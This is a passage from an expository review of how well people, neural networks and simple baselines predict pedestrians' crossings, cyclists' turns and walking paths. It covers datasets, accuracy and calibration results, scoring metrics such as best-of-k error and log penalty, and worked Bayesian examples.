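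This suggests that speed helps but that the models also use other information. Rahman and colleagues report 93% on PIE for a model without speed as an input, which also suggests that other information is useful. However, a model without the speed reading can still pick up the car's motion, because a pedestrian's rectangle grows as the car approaches and shifts sideways as it turns. Landry and Akhloufi describe an error involving this sideways shift, in which TrajFusionNet predicted that a person walking along the roadside would cross. The camera car was turning at an intersection, so the person moved sideways across the picture, much as someone crossing would.

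PedFormer's average precision for crossings was 0.95 when the car was stationary and 0.16 when it was going faster than 30 km/h. The decline mostly reflects how much rarer crossings were in front of fast cars. They made up about 79% of the stationary samples and 4% of the fast ones, so random guesses would score about 0.79 and 0.04. Rasouli and Kotseruba instead attribute the decline to the effect of the car's motion on the picture and to pedestrians being less certain what to do in front of a moving car. In the fast samples, PedFormer did about four times as well as guessing, but with such low precision, most of its warnings would still be false alarms.

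The dependence on speed matters more once the system controls the car. In the recordings, a human driver chose the speed and may have been responding to the pedestrian. If an automated car slows down only after predicting a crossing, its speed cannot be evidence for that prediction, so the system can no longer rely on the correlation found in the recordings.

Inputs can also contain other people's judgments more directly. Ashayer and colleagues report an F1 of 0.90 for predicting intention on PSI, the dataset in which drivers gave reasons for their estimates. Their model's inputs include features taken from those written reasons, which a car on the road would not have. Removing the group of inputs that combines encoded text with traffic information lowered F1 to 0.75, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that drop came from losing the text. On a larger version of the dataset, with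 204 videos instead of 110, the full model's F1 was 0.78.

### Testing on different streets

If a model has learned how pedestrians behave before crossing, it should also work on recordings from another city. Gesnouin and colleagues tested this with eleven models. They trained each separately on PIE, the full JAAD and its behavior subset, then tested every version on all three. They left out the car's speed because JAAD has no numerical record of it.

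All eleven models did much worse when trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the other way round. Some did worse than random guesses made in proportion to how often people cross. The ranking of the models also changed. I3D and C3D, two networks for recognizing actions in any video, did about as well as models designed for pedestrians.

Gesnouin and colleagues also averaged the predictions of each model's three versions to roughly estimate how the model would perform in varied conditions. The AUC of these averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.78 on PIE, from 0.56 to 0.76 on the full JAAD and from 0.51 to 0.63 on the behavior subset. This is an easier test than using a model in a new city, because one of the three versions had trained on data from the same source as the test.

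Averaging the three versions of I3D lowered its AUC on PIE to 0.64, from 0.72 for the version trained only on PIE. The AUC also fell from 0.76 to 0.73 on the full JAAD, but it rose from 0.56 to 0.62 on the behavior subset, perhaps because that subset is small and the other datasets supplied useful examples.

Gesnouin and colleagues also measured calibration, meaning whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Two of the averaged models, C3D and SPI-net, had nearly the same AUC on the full JAAD (0.70 and 0.71), but the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points for C3D and 22 for SPI-net. Deciding how hard a car should brake would require knowing how far to trust a prediction, which the usual scores don't measure.

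In 2026, Landry and Akhloufi trained each model once on PIE and the full JAAD together, again without speed, and tested it on each dataset. TrajFusionNet+ was 88% accurate on PIE, compared with 90% when it trained on PIE alone without speed, and its F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.77. On JAAD its accuracy was 89%, about the same as before, but its F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.65. Some older models did much worse. The accuracy of one from 2022 fell from 83% to 20% on the full JAAD. Its recall was 1.00 and its AUC 0.50, the scores a model would get by predicting that everybody will cross.

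These results are more encouraging than those from 2022, at least for the newest model. But Landry and Akhloufi trained their models on examples from both datasets, so the test shows whether one model can handle two familiar sources of video, not how TrajFusionNet+ would perform in a city absent from its training data.

### People and general-purpose AI models at night

PIE contains no night-time video and JAAD very little. For *NightSteps*, Takken and You (2026) collected dashboard-camera video taken after dark in Amsterdam, Buenos Aires, Hong Kong, Madrid, New York and Tokyo. They cut 115 two-second clips, each ending at the moment the pedestrian did or did not step out. Five licensed drivers watched the clips and predicted whether the pedestrian would cross. Takken and You also gave the clips to two general-purpose AI models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

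| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of five) | 88% | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 79% | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

Only 32 of the 115 pedestrians crossed, so always answering "no" would have been right 72% of the time. ChatGPT did somewhat better and Gemini did worse. With so few clips, ChatGPT's figure has a margin of error of about seven points either way. One person assigned all the labels, so a few may be wrong. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so these results don't measure what current ones can do.

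The 88% that people scored on the night clips is not comparable with the 93% that specialized models reach on PIE. The night clips are harder to see but run up to the moment of crossing, while those in the standard test stop at least a second earlier. Takken and You did not test the specialized models, so it's unknown how well they would do on the night clips.

Two of the clips show how someone can read an intention correctly and still predict the action wrongly. In one, from Buenos Aires, a pedestrian came out from behind a large object and walked quickly towards the road. All five people predicted that the pedestrian would cross, and both AI models predicted the opposite. The pedestrian stopped at the last moment, so the models were right, but the people may well have been right that the pedestrian meant to cross.

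In a clip from Madrid, a person stood at the roadside waiting for a traffic light. All five people and both models answered that the person would not cross, apparently because the person was standing still. The light then turned green and the person crossed. An observer could have correctly inferred that the person wanted to cross and was waiting, and still have answered wrong, because the clip did not show the signal.

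### What a crossing score leaves open

A high score on PIE or JAAD is good evidence that a system can predict who will cross in the next second or two when the streets and the behavior of human drivers resemble those in its training data. That is most of what matters for emergency braking, provided the system also does well when the car is moving.

A high score on crossing prediction is poor evidence that a system can recognize intentions. If someone used perfect predictions of every crossing in PIE as judgments of what pedestrians wanted, those judgments would match the viewers' for only 942 of the 1,842 people, or 51%. Almost all the disagreements would concern the 898 people who seemed to want to cross but did not do so in front of the car.

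The crossing label also depends on what the camera car did. Suppose someone is waiting at the kerb for a gap. If the driver keeps going, the label is "did not cross", and if the driver stops, it is probably "crossed", even though the person wanted to cross in both cases. Deciding whether an automated car should give way requires predicting what the person would do if it stopped, but the recording shows only how they responded to what the driver actually did.

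## Guessing which way a cyclist will turn

Researchers can check a guess about a cyclist's intentions more easily than one about a pedestrian at the kerb. If the road is clear, a rider who wants to turn left will usually do so within seconds, whatever the drivers nearby do, so the turn is fairly good evidence of what the rider intended. *Advancing the Age of Cycling* (Westerhuis, 2021) describes an experiment of this kind, which Westerhuis and de Waard first published in 2017.

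Westerhuis and de Waard followed cyclists through the Dutch city of Groningen on a bicycle with a camera on the front, staying about four to eight meters behind. The cyclists did not know anyone was filming them. The researchers selected 24 clips in which the rider gave no arm signal and did not have to give way to anyone. Each ten-second clip froze just before the rider began to steer into a turn, or at a similar distance from the junction if the rider went straight on. In an online survey, 108 people guessed which way each rider would go, rated how certain they were and chose the cues behind their guess from a list.

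Three clips came from a path where riders could only turn left or right. Participants guessed 44% of these correctly, which is no better than tossing a coin. The other 21 clips came from junctions where riders could go three ways:

| What the rider did | Guessed "left" | Guessed "straight" | Guessed "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned left | 42.3% | 38.2% | 19.5% |
| Went straight on | 12.7% | 72.7% | 14.7% |
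| Turned right | 13.3% | 48.2% | 38.5% |

Random guesses would be right a third of the time. In Westerhuis's analysis, participants did significantly better than that only for riders who went straight on. Part of that success came from answering "straight" so often. They chose it in 52% of their answers, although only 6 of the 21 riders went straight.

The same habit makes the results for turns look worse than they are. Participants guessed "left" for 42% of the riders who turned left and for 13% of the others, so they must have noticed some difference between them. The statistical test compared clips, and with only seven left turns and eight right turns, it could not have detected moderate skill. For left turns, Westerhuis's figures imply a margin of error of about plus or minus 24 percentage points.

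Participants who cycled further each week did no better than the others. But 104 of the 108 lived in the Netherlands, where people see cyclists every day, so this comparison does not show how someone who rarely sees a bicycle would do. Participants were right more often when they felt more certain, which suggests they could partly tell which clips were informative.

### What the riders did before turning

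Westerhuis and de Waard later noted each rider's position, speed, head movements and posture in the clips. Six of the seven riders who turned left had looked left at least once, compared with two of the eight who turned right and one of the six who went straight. This makes sense in a country that drives on the right, where a cyclist turning left has to cross the path of other traffic and a cyclist turning right usually doesn't.

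Many participants did not use the cyclist's head movements as a cue. They mentioned these movements for 52% of their correct guesses about left turns, but for only 16% of their incorrect ones. Participants who didn't use the cue may have missed the movement in a small video, or seen it and thought it meant nothing.

Participants also seem to have relied on speed, which didn't work as a cue. Those who mentioned it were more often right about riders who went straight and more often wrong about riders who turned. Westerhuis concludes that a fast cyclist is more likely to go straight, but in the clips, the riders who turned were slightly faster on average than those who went straight. A simpler explanation is that participants believed fast riders go straight and guessed accordingly, which helped only when the rider did go straight. Their mistake would then come from a misspecified model of how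 cyclists behave.

### Why Swedish observers did better

Hemeren, Johannesson and colleagues (2014), in *The use of visual cues to determine the intent of cyclists*, concluded that people are reasonably good at predicting which way a cyclist will turn. Observers were right over 80% of the time when the video stopped 3.5 meters before the crossing, 75% of the time at 6 meters, and 60% at 9 meters.

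One reason for the difference is the number of options. The Swedish riders could only turn left or go straight, so random guesses would be right half the time. If we count only the Groningen riders who turned left or went straight, and only guesses of "left" or "straight", participants' accuracy rises to 68%, between the Swedish results at 6 and 9 meters.

Distance also matters. Accuracy rose by at least 20 percentage points between the furthest and nearest stopping points, which are 5.5 meters apart, a little over a second's ride at 16 km/h. The Groningen clips stopped when the rider was about to steer, not at a measured distance, so we can't place them exactly on this scale.

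Westerhuis suggests that the results differ because the Swedish team filmed from six meters above the ground. But the same team got similar results with a much lower camera. In *Uppmärksamhet hos bilförare i möte med oskyddade trafikanter del II* (Hemeren, Johannesson and colleagues, 2014), 104 people watched clips filmed from 1.1 meters, about the height of a driver's eyes. When the rider wore plain dark clothes and the clip stopped 3.5 meters before the junction, viewers were right 82% of the time by day and 79% at night.

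However, these clips were easier in another way. Two riders performed all the turns on a closed training ground, and each participant watched 60 clips, which gave them time to get used to how the two moved. Riders who know they are being filmed may also look over their shoulder more obviously than someone cycling home. Westerhuis and de Waard filmed people without their knowledge to avoid this.

The Swedish team also tested whether making the riders' movements easier to see would help. They put fluorescent or reflective strips on the riders' joints and ran a stripe up the back and over the helmet. From behind, the stripe formed a single line that broke when the rider turned their head. With these strips, participants were right 95% to 97% of the time, compared with 88% to 92% when the rider wore an ordinary reflective vest. The junction and the distance were the same, so the improvement probably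 came from people seeing the cues more clearly.

People can notice a cue without using it well. In their earlier study, Hemeren and colleagues found that observers relied heavily on one strong cue, such as a clear head movement, and suggested that people are likely to miss a combination of weaker ones. A statistical model that combined five cues the observers had named (head movement, speed, pedaling, leaning and position on the path) was right just over 90% of the time.

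### How often a guess of "left" is right

When a cyclist looks about to turn left, the driver behind needs to judge how likely the turn is. As with the person at the bus stop, that likelihood depends partly on how common each goal is.

Suppose that equal numbers of cyclists turn left, go straight and turn right, and that a driver guesses as the Groningen participants did. The driver will guess "left" for 42.3% of those who turn left, 12.7% of those who go straight and 13.3% of those who turn right. The probability that a guess of "left" is right is then

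0.423 / (0.423 + 0.127 + 0.133) ≈ 62%

Now suppose that 80% of cyclists go straight and 10% turn each way. The driver reads each cyclist exactly as well as before, but the probability becomes

(0.1 × 0.423) / (0.1 × 0.423 + 0.8 × 0.127 + 0.1 × 0.133) ≈ 27%

Most guesses of "left" are now wrong because far more cyclists go straight than turn left. The driver mistakes only about one in eight of the cyclists going straight for left-turners, but they still outnumber the left-turners the driver recognizes.

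The second set of proportions is closer to those on some real streets. Oczko, Başaran and Dressler counted 457 rides straight on, 165 right turns and 58 left turns at a junction in Berlin (*Explainable LSTM-Based Cyclist Intention Prediction at Intersections*). With those proportions, a guess of "left" would be correct about 24% of the time.

A guess that a cyclist will turn left can be useful even if such guesses are right 27% of the time, because that cyclist is still nearly three times as likely to turn left as the average cyclist. That is a good reason not to overtake just before the junction. But always guessing "straight" would be right more often overall (80% of the time) than guessing as the Groningen participants did (66%).

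People would probably guess differently on such a street. A driver who knows that few cyclists turn left there would need clearer evidence before guessing "left", and so would wrongly guess "left" less often but miss more left turns. The participants' preference for "straight" may have come from this kind of experience. That preference lowered their scores because more than two thirds of the riders in the clips turned, but it would have helped them at the Berlin junction.

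### How far ahead machines can detect a turn

Oczko and colleagues trained a neural network on rides that Berlin cyclists had recorded with a smartphone app. Their best version used the phone's position, its estimated accuracy and the phone's rotation. For right turns and rides straight on, it gave the correct direction an average probability of at least 90% from 45 meters before the center of the junction. For left turns, the average reached 90% at 28 meters. At that distance the network predicted 199 of the 204 test rides correctly, but three of its five mistakes were among the 17 left turns.

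This seems far better than what people managed at 9 meters, but the tasks differ. Oczko and colleagues note that cyclists have often begun to turn by 45 meters, whereas the Groningen clips ended before the rider began to turn. The network had also trained on 476 other rides through the same junction. Since a position shows which street a rider is coming from, the network could learn where riders from that street usually go. The researchers also interpolated positions between GPS readings, which requires the later reading, and a live system would not have it yet.

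A test at another Berlin junction suggests that much of what the network had learned was specific to the first one. For rides straight on, it reached 90% only once the cyclist was within 20 meters, and its predictions of right turns were too poor to use. For left turns, it fell from 90% towards 80% as the cyclist came closer, whereas a system that recognized the beginnings of a turn should become more confident. The network's predictions improved considerably after retraining on just 20 rides from the new junction.

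Knowing a junction is a legitimate advantage in predicting which way a cyclist will turn, and drivers who live nearby have it too. But the advantage comes from knowing how often cyclists turn each way there, so a cyclist who does something unusual for that street will be the hardest to predict.

*Analysis of Cyclists' Turning Intentions at Intersections* (2026), a study from Dresden, reports shorter warning times. Its system combines possible routes from a map with the cyclist's position, heading, speed and rate of turning. It detected right turns up to three seconds before the cyclist would cross a vehicle's path. Position was the most reliable clue, with over 80% accuracy, but only in the last two seconds. Speed gave earlier but less stable clues. At the average speed of the Berlin cyclists who turned right, a cyclist travels about 12 meters in three seconds and about 8 in two.

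Using only motion sensors on the bicycle may give even less warning. In *Cycling Maneuver Prediction Using Bicycle-mounted Motion Sensors*, de Smit had 20 people ride through an artificial junction marked out with cones. The system predicted their maneuvers well (an F1 score of 0.92), but only a quarter of a second ahead, in which time a cyclist travels about a meter.

### Until the paths diverge

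Some turns give no warning. Two of the left-turning cyclists that the Berlin network missed had ridden straight ahead until they reached the center of the junction. In Groningen, one rider who turned right had kept the same position, speed and posture throughout the clip and had not moved their head. No observer could have used the recorded behavior to distinguish these riders from cyclists going straight on.

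Bayes' rule shows why. For two possible goals, it can be written as a ratio:

P(left | behavior) / P(straight | behavior) = [P(behavior | left) / P(behavior | straight)] × [P(left) / P(straight)]

If a cyclist is equally likely to behave this way with either goal, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the observer can rely only on how common each goal is. The observer can't distinguish the two goals by watching until the cyclist does something that is more likely with one than the other.

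A cyclist about to turn left may look over their shoulder while still riding straight, so an observer who can see their head gets an earlier clue than one who knows only their position. This may partly explain why the Berlin network had the most trouble with left turns, while people in Groningen found them slightly easier than right turns. The network also had only 41 left turns to learn from, which may matter more.

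What someone doesn't do can also be evidence of their goal, as when the dot in the maze experiment by Baker and colleagues passed up a short cut. Five of the six Groningen riders who went straight had not looked left beforehand, compared with one of the seven who turned left. A cyclist who reaches the junction without looking left is therefore less likely to turn left.

Until cyclists with different goals start to behave differently, an observer can do no better than give each goal its proper probability. The Groningen survey didn't allow this, because participants had to choose a direction. Someone who correctly believed that a rider was equally likely to turn right or go straight would have been marked wrong half the time.

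The turn shows only which road the cyclist takes next, not where they are going. A cyclist going to a school and another going to a bakery further along the same road both turn left, and their behavior differs only when the first one stops at the school.

### Arm signals and glances

A cyclist can make a planned turn clear earlier by holding out an arm, even while riding exactly like someone who is going straight on. An arm signal differs from a head turn because the cyclist makes it to tell other people something. Mohammadi, Bianchi Piccinini and Dozza (2023), in *How do cyclists interact with motorized vehicles at unsignalized intersections?*, call this explicit communication. In implicit communication, people reveal something through their behavior whether they mean to or not. For example, a cyclist who looks over their shoulder usually wants to know whether a car is coming, and the driver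 behind learns something only as a side effect.

People look around for many reasons but seldom hold out an arm unless they are going to turn. Suppose again that 10% of cyclists turn left, 10% turn right and 80% go straight. If cyclists looked left as often as those in the Groningen clips, someone who looked left would have about a 35% chance of turning left. That estimate is rough because it comes from only 21 riders. Now suppose that 40% of cyclists who turn left signal first, and that one in 200 of the others holds out their left arm for some other reason. With these invented figures, a cyclist who signals left has a 90% chance of turning left.

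The absence of a signal is much weaker evidence. With the same invented figures, a cyclist who doesn't signal still has a 6% chance of turning left, down from 10%. In Groningen, most of the cyclists filmed gave no arm signal, according to *Do we ‘know’ what other cyclists are about to do?*, a Mindwise blog article about the experiment. Fang and López (2019), in *Intention Recognition of Pedestrians and Cyclists by 2D Pose Estimation*, collected 219 examples of arm signals to train a system to recognize them, and explicitly assumed that cyclists follow the rule to signal. Such a system can't tell a driver what to expect from a cyclist who doesn't signal.

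Deliberate signals were even rarer when cyclists met cars in Gothenburg. Mohammadi and colleagues studied 105 encounters between one cyclist and one car at a junction without traffic lights, and modeled which would go first. Only three cyclists made a hand gesture, all after it was settled who would go first, apparently to thank the driver for letting them pass.

The incidental cues were more useful. If a cyclist stopped pedaling before the point where cyclists usually began to brake or accelerate, the odds that the car would go first were about three times as high. Speeds and arrival times mattered more than pedaling or looking. The full model was right 83% of the time, but it would probably do worse on new encounters, because Mohammadi and colleagues added 31 artificial cases, made to resemble the real ones, before testing it.

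The meaning of a look at the car is less clear. Going by the model's numbers, cyclists who looked were more likely to go first, but Mohammadi and colleagues describe the opposite in their text. They interpret the look as a demand for right of way in one passage, and in another they treat looking and not pedaling as signs that a cyclist is considering giving way. Both interpretations are plausible, because a cyclist may look to check that the driver is stopping or to decide whether to stop themselves.

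A cyclist's hand signal and glance may not be two separate pieces of evidence. *Analysis of Cycling Behavior in Bicycle Simulator Studies* (Tam, 2021) found that participants who raised a hand were 3.3 times more likely to turn their head. Tam suggests that a system could use one gesture to infer the other and predict a maneuver with more confidence. But if most people who signal also look, seeing the look after the signal adds little information, and a system that treated the two as independent would overestimate the chance of a turn.

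Arm signals can be unreliable because cyclists may forget to signal, change their minds afterwards or mislead others on purpose. The observer also has to know the convention. A glance doesn't depend on the cyclist's honesty in the same way, as long as the cyclist looks only to see. But if automated cars stopped whenever a cyclist looked at them, cyclists would have a reason to look just to make the cars stop, and a glance would no longer show that the cyclist was about to turn.

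## One past, several plausible futures

While a cyclist is still riding straight, more than one future is possible, but a recording shows only what the cyclist did. Suppose a forecaster gives a person crossing a square a 70% chance of passing to the left of a fountain and a 30% chance of passing to the right. If the person goes right, those probabilities may still have been exactly correct. One could check the forecast against many similar moments, as meteorologists check a 70% chance of rain, but no two moments on a street are quite alike, so someone has to decide which ones count as similar.

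Researchers describe a future as multimodal when several distinct continuations are plausible.

### Steering the same pedestrian onward

In *The Garden of Forking Paths*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2019) created a dataset in which the same moment continues in several ways. They rebuilt seven filmed places in a driving simulator and made the people and vehicles move as they had in the videos. They then chose moments when a pedestrian could plausibly have headed for any of several places, such as a parked car or the door of a building.

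Ten people supplied the continuations. They watched the first five seconds of a scene, then steered the pedestrian towards a destination the researchers had set. They had to move naturally, avoid collisions and arrive within 10.4 seconds. They produced 750 paths from 127 starting situations, an average of 5.9 per situation. Each situation had about three destinations, and each destination about two paths, so a forecaster could identify the destination correctly and still get the route wrong.

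This dataset, Forking Paths, shows which futures are possible but not how often each would occur. If two of six annotators walked to the car, they did so because the researchers sent them there. It also doesn't show how often pedestrians face a real choice of destinations, because the researchers picked moments that offered one. The other people in the scene repeated their recorded movements whatever the annotator did, so they couldn't step aside.

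### Scoring only the closest guess

The usual score for a predicted path is its average displacement error (ADE). If *y*ₜ is the person's actual position at time step *t*, ŷₜ is the predicted position and *T* is the number of steps, then

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

where the bars stand for straight-line distance. A forecaster that offers *k* paths usually gets the score of the closest one:

minADEₖ = minᵢ (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ − yₜ‖

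with *i* running from 1 to *k*. Researchers average this over everyone in the test, often with *k* = 20. The reasoning is that a forecaster shouldn't lose points for including a plausible path that the person happened not to take.

However, this score ignores how likely the forecaster considered each path. Suppose that 90% of the people walking along a certain pavement stay on it and 10% cross the road, always along the same two paths. Two forecasters both offer exactly these paths, but with different probabilities:

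| | Chance of staying | Chance of crossing | minADE₂ | Average log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecaster | 90% | 10% | 0 m | 0.33 |
| Badly wrong forecaster | 1% | 99% | 0 m | 4.15 |

Both forecasters have perfect best-of-two scores because one of each forecaster's two paths is always right. A car that relied on the second forecaster would brake for almost everyone on the pavement. The last column gives the average penalty over many people, where the penalty is −ln *p* and *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probabilities.

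Some tests of vehicle forecasts use a simpler correction. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, describes a score that adds (1 − *p*)² to the error of the closest path, where *p* is that path's probability. This would expose the second forecaster. But with three or more paths, a forecaster can score better by misstating the probabilities. If the true chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, the average penalty is 0.40 for stating them and 0.39 for stating 61%, 36% and 3%.

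Best-of-*k* scoring also rewards forecasters for spreading out their guesses. In *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, Thiede and Brahma (2019) found that when a forecaster trains on this score with many guesses, the distribution it learns approaches the square root of the true probability density. They confirmed this in a simulation with outcomes along a line. Suppose that 90% of pedestrians step off at random points along one stretch of kerb, and 10% along another of the same length. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in a ratio of three to one, so the forecaster does best by placing 75% of its guesses on the first stretch and 25% on the second. The extra guesses on the second stretch prevent a few large errors.

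The other guesses can be poor without affecting the score. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) reports that only some of the paths generated by two neural forecasters had low errors. Picking out the best path requires knowing what the person did next, which a car doesn't know when it has to act.

### Average paths and missing paths

Suppose half the people approaching a tree pass two meters to its left and half pass two meters to its right, and a forecaster must predict a single path. Predicting a path straight into the tree gives a squared error of 4 every time. Predicting the left path gives an error of 0 half the time and 16 the other half, for an average of 8. A forecaster trained to minimize squared error will therefore predict a path that nobody takes, a failure called mode averaging.

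The error from predicting only one path can be hard to notice when the possible paths are close together. In *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba*, Al-Tawil, Jung and Al-Hamadi (2026) found that their model predicted the initial direction of a turn correctly but underestimated how sharp the turn was. They attribute this to having the model predict one path instead of several.

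Mode collapse occurs when a forecaster that should offer several futures repeats one of them, for example by drawing twenty paths that all pass to the left of the tree. Best-of-20 scoring penalizes this whenever someone goes right, so it is useful alongside other scores. The log penalty discourages averaging, collapse and needless spreading. Probability placed on the tree leaves less for the paths on either side, and a forecaster that gives almost no probability to the right-hand path receives a large penalty when someone takes it.

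On Forking Paths, Liang and colleagues' model beat Social GAN, an earlier model that also generates many paths, by about a tenth on distance error and by a very large margin on the log penalty. In the angled camera views, the closest of its twenty paths missed by 169 pixels on average, compared with 187 for Social GAN. A third model, Next, matched Social GAN's 187 with a single path, although it also used the video images. On the log penalty for the first prediction step, Liang and colleagues' model scored 2.2 and Social GAN about 10.

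The log penalty is difficult to apply to whole paths. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) notes that many current models output either a fixed set of paths or a separate probability map for each moment. Separate maps might correctly give a 50% chance of "left" at two seconds and again at four, but they don't show whether the people on the left at two seconds are still there at four.

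### Predicting that people keep walking

In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) tested a model that assumes people keep walking in the same direction at the same speed, so it needs only a person's last two positions. They used it to predict the next 4.8 seconds of movement in ETH/UCY, two collections of overhead recordings with 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes.

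This constant-velocity forecast had an average error of 0.39 meters, compared with 0.44 for RED and 0.45 for SR-LSTM, the two leading neural models that predicted a single path. Schöller and colleagues then drew twenty straight paths, turning each by a random angle, and scored only the one closest to the person's actual path. Its error was 0.28 meters, compared with 0.32 for Social GAN and 0.54 for SoPhie, which also generate many paths. The random angles contained no information about which way anyone would turn, so a method can get a good best-of-20 score just by spreading out its guesses.

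The straight-line forecasts did better on average, but their advantage varied by scene. Social GAN did better than the scattered straight lines in three of the five scenes. Most of the constant-velocity forecast's lead over RED came from one scene, outside a hotel. Without that scene, its average error would be 0.42 meters and RED's would be 0.43.

In the hotel scene, most people walked up or down the picture. The networks had trained on the other four scenes, where people mostly walked across it, and had learned to predict sideways movement. When Schöller and colleagues randomly rotated the training paths, RED's error at the hotel fell to 0.30 meters, close to the constant-velocity forecast's 0.27. As with the Berlin network that predicted cyclists' turns, learning the usual directions in one place led to errors in another.

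Two later studies repeated the comparison with newer models. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) tested five neural models on ETH/UCY. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad, 2024) tested four on more than four hours of recordings from a self-driving research car in Tartu, Estonia. The table gives average errors in meters.

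| | Constant velocity, one path | Best neural model, one path | Best neural model, closest of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schöller and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.32 (of 20) |
| Uhlemann and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.23 (of 20) |
| Zabolotnii and colleagues | 1.61 | 1.75 | 0.92 (of 10) |

The first two rows use the same recordings. Their constant-velocity errors probably differ because Schöller and colleagues included people who left the camera's view less than a second into the forecast, and shorter forecasts have smaller errors. In Tartu, the neural models were at a disadvantage because they were trained on other datasets and relied on the car's imperfect detections.

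When each model was limited to one predicted path, none of the newer models beat constant velocity. Uhlemann and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the neural models predicting that people who were standing still would walk off. But every method, including constant velocity, failed when people started or stopped walking, which are often the moments that matter most to a driver.

Best-of-20 errors have continued to fall. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lists an error of 0.20 meters on ETH/UCY for a neural model called MoFlow. But on a dataset that none of the methods had been trained on, short programs written by a language model did better than MoFlow and the other neural models tested.

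There is less evidence of progress on single paths. In *Seeing Beyond the Next Step* (2026), the most likely paths from three models, old and new, missed by 1.02 to 1.09 meters on the ETH scene. Zhao and colleagues list 1.01 meters for constant velocity on the same scene. Al-Tawil and colleagues report a much lower single-path error of 0.29 meters across all five scenes. But they compare it with other models' best-of-20 scores, and a caption in their paper mentions the "best prediction" among several samples, so it's unclear whether the figure is for one path.

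Learned models have a clearer advantage in estimating probabilities. Safaei (2026), in *Probabilistic Pedestrian Forecasts from a Handheld Phone*, compared a neural network with a constant-velocity forecast surrounded by a bell-shaped spread fitted to data. The network typically gave the person's actual position 4.8 seconds later about 4.5 times as much probability density on drone footage, and about four times as much on recordings from a ground-level camera.

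On new video from a handheld phone, the factor fell to about 1.6. In forecasts 4.8 seconds ahead, areas that should have contained the person 90% of the time did so only 76% of the time. Safaei had no record of these people's true positions, so the forecasts were scored against the tracking system's own later measurements. After both forecasts' probabilities were adjusted to suit phone video, the network had a significant advantage only at 1.2 seconds ahead.

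*Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) found that a robot moved through a crowd more smoothly and safely with learned forecasts than with a simple baseline. Learned models are therefore still worth developing, despite the constant-velocity result. But constant velocity does well without considering goals, which is a reason to doubt that a low position error shows that a model has identified anyone's goal.

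### Three reasons for a split forecast

A forecaster may give "left" and "right" equal chances because it lacks information, because the person has not decided, or because the person's next move depends on what somebody else does. The log penalty is the same in all three cases, but improving the forecast would require different data in each.

Sometimes the person has decided but the observer has missed the evidence. *Legs Over Arms* (2026) tested forecasts from a robot's viewpoint with and without the positions of people's joints. Adding the leg joints lowered the log penalty from 0.86 to 0.65, and the average error of the most likely path from 0.71 to 0.61 meters. Some of the uncertainty therefore came from information that was available on the street but missing from the input. Better cameras, longer observation or a bus timetable could reduce such uncertainty further.

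If the person hasn't decided, as may have been true of the PIE pedestrians absorbed in their phones, a better camera won't help predict what they will do. More recordings would show how often people in this position end up going left, and help a forecaster replace a careless guess of 50% with an accurate estimate of 70%. Waiting also helps, but only because the person eventually decides.

A person can also have a settled intention that depends on what someone else does, such as to cross if the car slows down and otherwise wait. *From Recognition to Prediction* (Liang, 2021) points out that people may form their intentions early and still change their path because of others. The car's controller could resolve some of this uncertainty by choosing what the car does. It would need separate forecasts of what the person will do if the car brakes and if it drives on, and data on how similar people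 respond to each.

*PeRoI* (2025), a set of recordings of people meeting robots, shows why such data must cover different machines. Some people avoided a robot, some ignored it and some approached it, depending on its form and how it moved. *SICNav-Diffusion* (2025) reports another navigation experiment, in which the robot's planner seemed to make people move away. A forecaster trained on people walking with no robot present would miss these reactions.

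One result suggests that pedestrians' responses to one another matter little on ordinary walkways. Schöller and colleagues gave two neural networks the true future positions of each pedestrian's twelve nearest neighbors, which no real system could have. The average error rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44 meters for one network and from 0.41 to 0.44 for the other. Either neighbors seldom changed anyone's path by much, or the networks hadn't learned to use the information. One network predicted a path straight into people who were standing still, which is some evidence for the second explanation. The experiment also included only pedestrians, and people have more reason to respond to a car.

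### Whether an undecided person has a goal

Someone who has just left an office to get lunch may not have decided between a café on the left and one on the right. Until they decide, their goal is to eat but not to reach a particular café, so there is no choice of café for an observer to infer.

The person's tastes, hunger and budget may already determine which café they will choose, so an observer who knew enough about them could predict the choice before they made it. The observer would then be predicting a goal the person is going to form, not discovering one they already have. This difference matters in practice because news of a long queue at one café could change the choice without changing anything the person wanted when they left the office.

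Forking Paths can't show how well forecasters handle people who haven't decided where they are going, because its annotators knew their destination before they took the first step. Only the observer was uncertain about where they were heading.

A method that assumes everyone has a goal will tend to find one. Suppose a system considers only the two cafés and starts by giving each a 50% chance. It assumes that each step goes leftward with probability 0.6 if the person is heading for the left café, and 0.4 if they are heading for the right one. After five leftward steps, the probability of the left café is

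0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) ≈ 88%

The person may only have been strolling while deciding. If the system had also considered "undecided", with an equal starting chance and a 0.5 probability of stepping left, it would have given 65% for the left café, 26% for undecided and 9% for the right café. If so, the first model was misspecified because it left out what the person was actually doing.

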